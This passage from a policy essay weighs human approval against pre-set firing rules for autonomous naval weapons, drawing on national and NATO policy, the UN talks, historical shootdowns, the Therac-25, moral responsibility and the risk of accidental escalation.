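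The committee's draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would require personnel to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons (U.S. Senate, 2026). It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. None of this was law by 8 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated that day, also includes a section on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels.

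### Britain, NATO, China and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A captain who writes a firing rule could satisfy the policy without approving any individual shot.

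NATO's 2021 strategy on AI commits members to six principles, including human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Under the strategy, each member decides who approves a launch, so two allied frigates in the same group may follow different national rules.

China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of such weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn beyond what people expect. A close-in gun with an off switch would not fit this definition. Like the American directive, the paper is a statement of policy and does not show how Chinese captains set their systems.

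States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on 11 non-binding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They work by consensus, so any state can block a text, and by the end of 2025 they had produced no binding rule. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. Definitions are one obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

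### Approval for every shot

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, uses his own mistake to argue for human decisions. He describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised the shots, two Rangers were wounded, and he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

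Ramos accepts that AI might have spotted a contradiction in the reports that day. He objects to letting software decide, because he thinks it matches patterns but cannot infer intent or weigh a situation as a soldier does. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand makes the moral point more directly, saying that lethal decisions need "a conscience, not just an algorithm".

The law of war also gives a practical reason for human approval, because a commander has to judge before an attack whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. No sensor measures either quantity, and the two have no common unit. A person can also show restraint that nobody wrote into a rule, as the captain of the Chandler did in 1988 by waiting when a missile approached. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the process makes it easier to kill and therefore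 easier to go to war.

One objection to requiring approval is that a person approved the shots at Flight 655 and probably the one at the Tornado. Supporters can reply that removing the person would not have corrected the false information. This is true of the Tornado, because the computer's label would have triggered automatic fire too. The reply is less convincing for Flight 655, which was far too high and slow to meet a firing rule written for sea-skimming missiles, so a machine with such narrow limits would have been safer than the crew.

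Ramos writes mainly about ground combat and concedes that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. But navies also fight in crowded waters, which this concession doesn't cover. The Gulf in 1988 was crowded with airliners, gunboats and merchant ships, and Houthi forces have hidden among fishing boats in the Red Sea.

As a compromise, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defence. Inspectors could easily test for a minimum time, but a five-second rule would not have changed the decision of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had about a minute, or of Captain Rogers, who had several. The rule could prevent a system from giving operators too little time to use a veto, but it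 could not ensure that they had anything to check.

### Limits set in advance

The main alternative lets a commander decide what the system may fire at, where and for how long, and then supervise it. The American directive allows this, and so would the Coons and Reed bill. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, told NOTUS that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology. He also wants Congress to protect the central role of people in decisions to use force, which suggests that supporters of this approach do not think it removes people from those decisions.

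The best argument for deciding by rule in advance is that the captain's judgment may be better then. A captain writing a rule in the morning can consult the flight schedule, a lawyer and the officers who know the weapon, but may have only ten seconds and one display when a missile appears. The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

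Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that supervision fails in real operations, because automation bias and short decision times lead the supervisor to accept whatever the system decides. The experiments and the 2003 shootdowns lend this objection considerable support. A captain can address it by choosing limits that would be acceptable even if the supervisor never intervened. A rule allowing the system to engage very fast, very low missiles far from any friendly aircraft may pass that test. The earlier example does not, because the returning jet's safety depended on somebody noticing its damaged transponder.

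Another weakness is that an officer's earlier decision may no longer suit the situation. A navy could make each rule expire after an hour, or whenever the friendly flight plan changes, unless an officer renews it. But officers might start renewing rules out of habit, and a rule that lapsed during a raid would leave the ship exposed. Linking expiry to changes in the flight plan seems better than relying on a time limit alone, because the officer then has new information to consider.

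### Machine speed

In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and the entrepreneur Amir Husain described a coming form of conflict they called "hyperwar", in which people would make almost none of the decisions during combat. Applied to ships, the argument is that a crew that has to approve each shot separately can run out of time in a raid, so a navy that requires separate approval would lose ships to one that doesn't.

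Enemy jamming strengthens the argument for uncrewed vessels. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants a legal minimum of human involvement, calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that American policy has to account for what adversaries are doing. The White House memorandum asserts that competitors use these systems with little regard for human oversight, but it gives no evidence.

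An adversary's haste would not make a navy's own software more accurate, and an enemy can exploit fast, predictable rules. Once it learned the firing criteria, it could send cheap decoys that met those criteria until the ship ran out of interceptors. Human operators also waste missiles on decoys, but they may suspect a trick after a few, whereas software following a fixed rule keeps firing until somebody changes the rule.

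The saturation argument also applies only to defence. If an enemy automates its missile attacks, the ship needs to shoot down missiles faster, but headquarters does not necessarily need to choose buildings to strike any faster. A mobile launcher is a harder case, because it may fire again within minutes and destroying it protects the ship. Even then, the crew can defend against the next missile automatically while a person decides whether to attack the launcher and anyone near it.

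Reliability is a separate problem for systems based on machine learning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Amodei said such weapons might prove critical to defence, but that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them yet. The service also says the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Amodei's warning is a good reason not to let a language model control a launcher, but it has little bearing on Phalanx or an Aegis doctrine statement, because a crew can read the criteria they use.

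### When the human is nominal

Mikey Dickerson, who founded the U.S. Digital Service, a government technology office, does not find the phrase "human in the loop" reassuring. In Military Times, Dickerson calls a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure". Like Hawley, who studied Patriot crews, Dickerson expects the operator's attention to drift, and adds that the operator's skills decline until the operator can no longer supervise the system.

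Dickerson's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with an unhelpful error message, and operators had to press P to continue. They did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, so pressing the key no longer showed that anyone had checked for a problem. Software flaws led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, the operator unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses by restarting the machine several times.

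Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). On this view, a navy should focus on testing, better displays and holding designers to account, because having a nominal approver makes everyone else feel safe enough to neglect this work.

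Testing has limits too. To be 95 per cent confident that a system wrongly fires in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, a navy would need about 30,000 representative trials without an error. Most would have to be simulations, which contain only the situations somebody thought to include. A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The Arms Control Association reports that the proposed Pentagon budget would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. Testing is a poor reason to drop human approval if the testing is not done.

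Critics of nominal human approval can answer that nobody has run 30,000 trials of the human check either. That is a fair reply, and it means navies should test the crew and the software together. Dickerson's criticism applies only to a person whose sole job is to approve, so it is a stronger argument for giving the approver independent information than for removing the approver.

### Who could have known and done otherwise?

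On most accounts of blame, a person is responsible only if they knew, or could have found out, what was happening and could have acted differently. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a sufficiently autonomous weapon could leave nobody who met these conditions. He reasoned that the programmer could not have predicted the attack, the commander could not have controlled it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. This gap in responsibility is small for a doctrine statement, because a captain can work out in advance what it will do, but larger for a trained classifier that fails on an unfamiliar boat.

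Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the international debate in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by setting two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

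In the example of the friendly jet with a damaged transponder, the firing rule does not respond to the most important fact, that the jet is friendly. The outcome could still be traced to the captain who wrote the rule and knew its limits. The second condition probably did not hold on the Gettysburg, because the crew making the decision did not understand how badly their identification equipment was working.

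The table applies the ordinary test of blame to four cases.

| Case | What those in charge could have found out | What they could have done | What made this harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The aircraft was climbing | Ask for a second reading of its height | Large screens without altitude |
| Tornado | Its flight path did not fit the label | Wait a few more seconds | Broad criteria and missing communications equipment |
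| Gettysburg | Some jets were still in the air | Ask the carrier before firing | Unreliable IFF and a late change of plan |
| Minab | The imagery was years old | Order a new image | Unconnected databases |

In all four cases, somebody could have acted differently, but others had made the right action less likely. An inquiry that examines only the operator will miss what those others did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the accident absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs an impact, and the technology keeps its reputation.

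Excusing operators whenever the equipment was faulty would be wrong too, since crews always work with some faulty equipment. A better rule would hold officers responsible for what they could reasonably have discovered, and designers and senior commanders responsible for making it discoverable. The American directive already gives designers part of this duty by requiring displays that trained operators can readily understand and that give "transparent feedback on system status". A console that shows old IFF replies without marking them as old seems to fall short. If so, those responsible for building and maintaining it deserve the same scrutiny as the captain.

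### Three cases

The figures below come from the earlier formula for when a human check is worthwhile, again assuming that operators reject half of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones. All inputs are invented.

| Case | Share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong | How many times worse a wrong action must be than a lost right one for the check to pay |
|---|---|---|
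| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 1 in 1,000 | About 100 |
| Unidentified aircraft near an air corridor | 1 in 2 | 0.1 |
| Planned strike on a building | 1 in 100 | About 10 |

If a supersonic missile that gets through kills 18.5 people on average, as in the earlier example, a wrong shot would have to kill about 1,850 people, more than any airliner carries, before requiring approval was worthwhile. The case for approval is probably even weaker, because that figure assumes the operator catches half of the errors, which is unlikely in ten seconds. The officer would also have almost no chance to get information the computer lacks, so requiring approval would create somebody to blame without adding much judgment. A captain can fairly answer instead for the earlier decision to activate the rule, knowing where friendly aircraft would be.

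This result depends on the machine being wrong only once in 1,000 times. If friendly jets regularly fly low and fast through the same area, the figure no longer holds, and the captain needs tighter limits or a person to approve each shot.

When an unidentified aircraft is near an air corridor, a human check is worth making even if wrongly shooting the aircraft down would be only a tenth as bad as missing an attacker. The moral argument also favours human approval, and the argument that approval takes too long hardly applies, because the crew usually has minutes to decide.

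Human approval alone is not enough, as the Vincennes showed. The system should also be able to warn of a possible mistake. Suppose it could not start a shot but could delay one by warning the captain whenever someone tried to fire at a climbing track with a civil code inside an air corridor. If people wrongly approve firing on one airliner in 100 and the warning fails to stop the shot one time in five, the combined risk is one in 500, provided the two failures are independent. An attacker could imitate an airliner, so the captain would need the power to overrule the warning after a separate check, such as a call to air traffic control.

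Rejecting a correct target usually does much less harm in a planned strike, because the target building will still be there the next day. A wrong strike may kill scores of people. The check therefore easily passes the threshold of ten, even if it takes hours.

Directive 3000.09 does little to address this case. Under the directive, a Tomahawk aimed at a building that a person has selected is a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the information behind the selection was poor. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, which the defence analyst Bryan Clark called a "big change" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). CSIS analysts go further and argue for treating the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system.

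Extending the directive would help only if it changed what the approver sees. At Minab, another signature on the same outdated entry would have achieved nothing. A form requiring the date of the latest image and the name of whoever had checked it would have made the problem hard to overlook. The Senate committee's proposed records of target selection would serve a similar purpose after a strike by letting investigators establish whether the error came from software or a person.

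### Accidental escalation between navies

Warships of rival countries often operate close to each other in peacetime, so a mistaken shot can start a conflict as well as kill people. In December 2018, Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft. South Korea denied it, and the dispute lasted for years, but nobody fired. A rule that treated such a radar signal as proof of an attack could have led two American allies to shoot at each other. But the same kind of signal came minutes before the attack on the Stark, so a crew cannot ignore it.

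Political leaders also need time to decide whether to retaliate, a choice that automatic retaliation would remove. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

The risk is greatest when two automated forces respond to each other. Suppose ten ships on each side spend 30 days in contact, and each ship has a one in 10,000 chance per day of firing at the other side by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken shot is about 6 per cent. If the other side always returns fire automatically, the chance of an exchange of fire is the same. If captains hold fire four times out of five, it falls to about 1.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how restraint can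 help even when it doesn't prevent the first mistake.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame run by the research organisation RAND. One game cannot show how likely this is in a real crisis, because its players and designers shaped what happened.

Automatic defence can also prevent escalation. If a ship destroys an incoming missile, its government has no dead sailors to avenge and more time to find out whether the launch was deliberate. A navy could allow automatic fire at missiles in flight but require a person to approve any shot at the ship or aircraft that launched them. This would somewhat slow the response to an enemy preparing a second salvo, but it would leave the decision most likely to start a war to someone who can consult a superior.

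Navies already have agreements to prevent misunderstandings. The 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which both the United States and China accepted, discourages crews from aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars at other ships. An uncrewed vessel would need the same restrictions in its software. Its designers would also have to decide how it should respond if another navy broke them, preferably by moving away and reporting the incident.

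### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some objections to automatic fire rest on beliefs about the facts, and others rest on values. If a long trial proved that automatic fire within strict limits killed fewer innocent people and lost fewer sailors than approval of every shot, only the objections based on values would remain. One such value is that a human being should take responsibility for every killing, even if more people die as a result.

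Dickerson's argument is almost entirely factual, since it depends on how people behave when approving is their only job. Rounds's concern about adversaries is factual too. Gillibrand's appeal to conscience is mainly about values. Ramos's argument combines the two, because researchers can test whether AI can judge a confused situation but not whether a commander ought to be responsible for the decision.

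Navies could settle some of the factual questions fairly soon by testing their crews in simulators and recording how often friendly aircraft meet a firing rule. It is harder to find out how a rival navy sets its weapons. The effect of automation on the risk of war may never be known with much confidence, because crises that could lead to war are rare and no two are alike.

People disagree about how much danger sailors should accept to protect the passengers of a foreign airliner, and better data would not resolve the disagreement. Some think a navy owes its own crew more protection, while others argue that sailors accepted a risk that the passengers did not. The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it leaves much of this choice to programme officials and captains, who make it whenever they set a height limit or switch on a firing rule.
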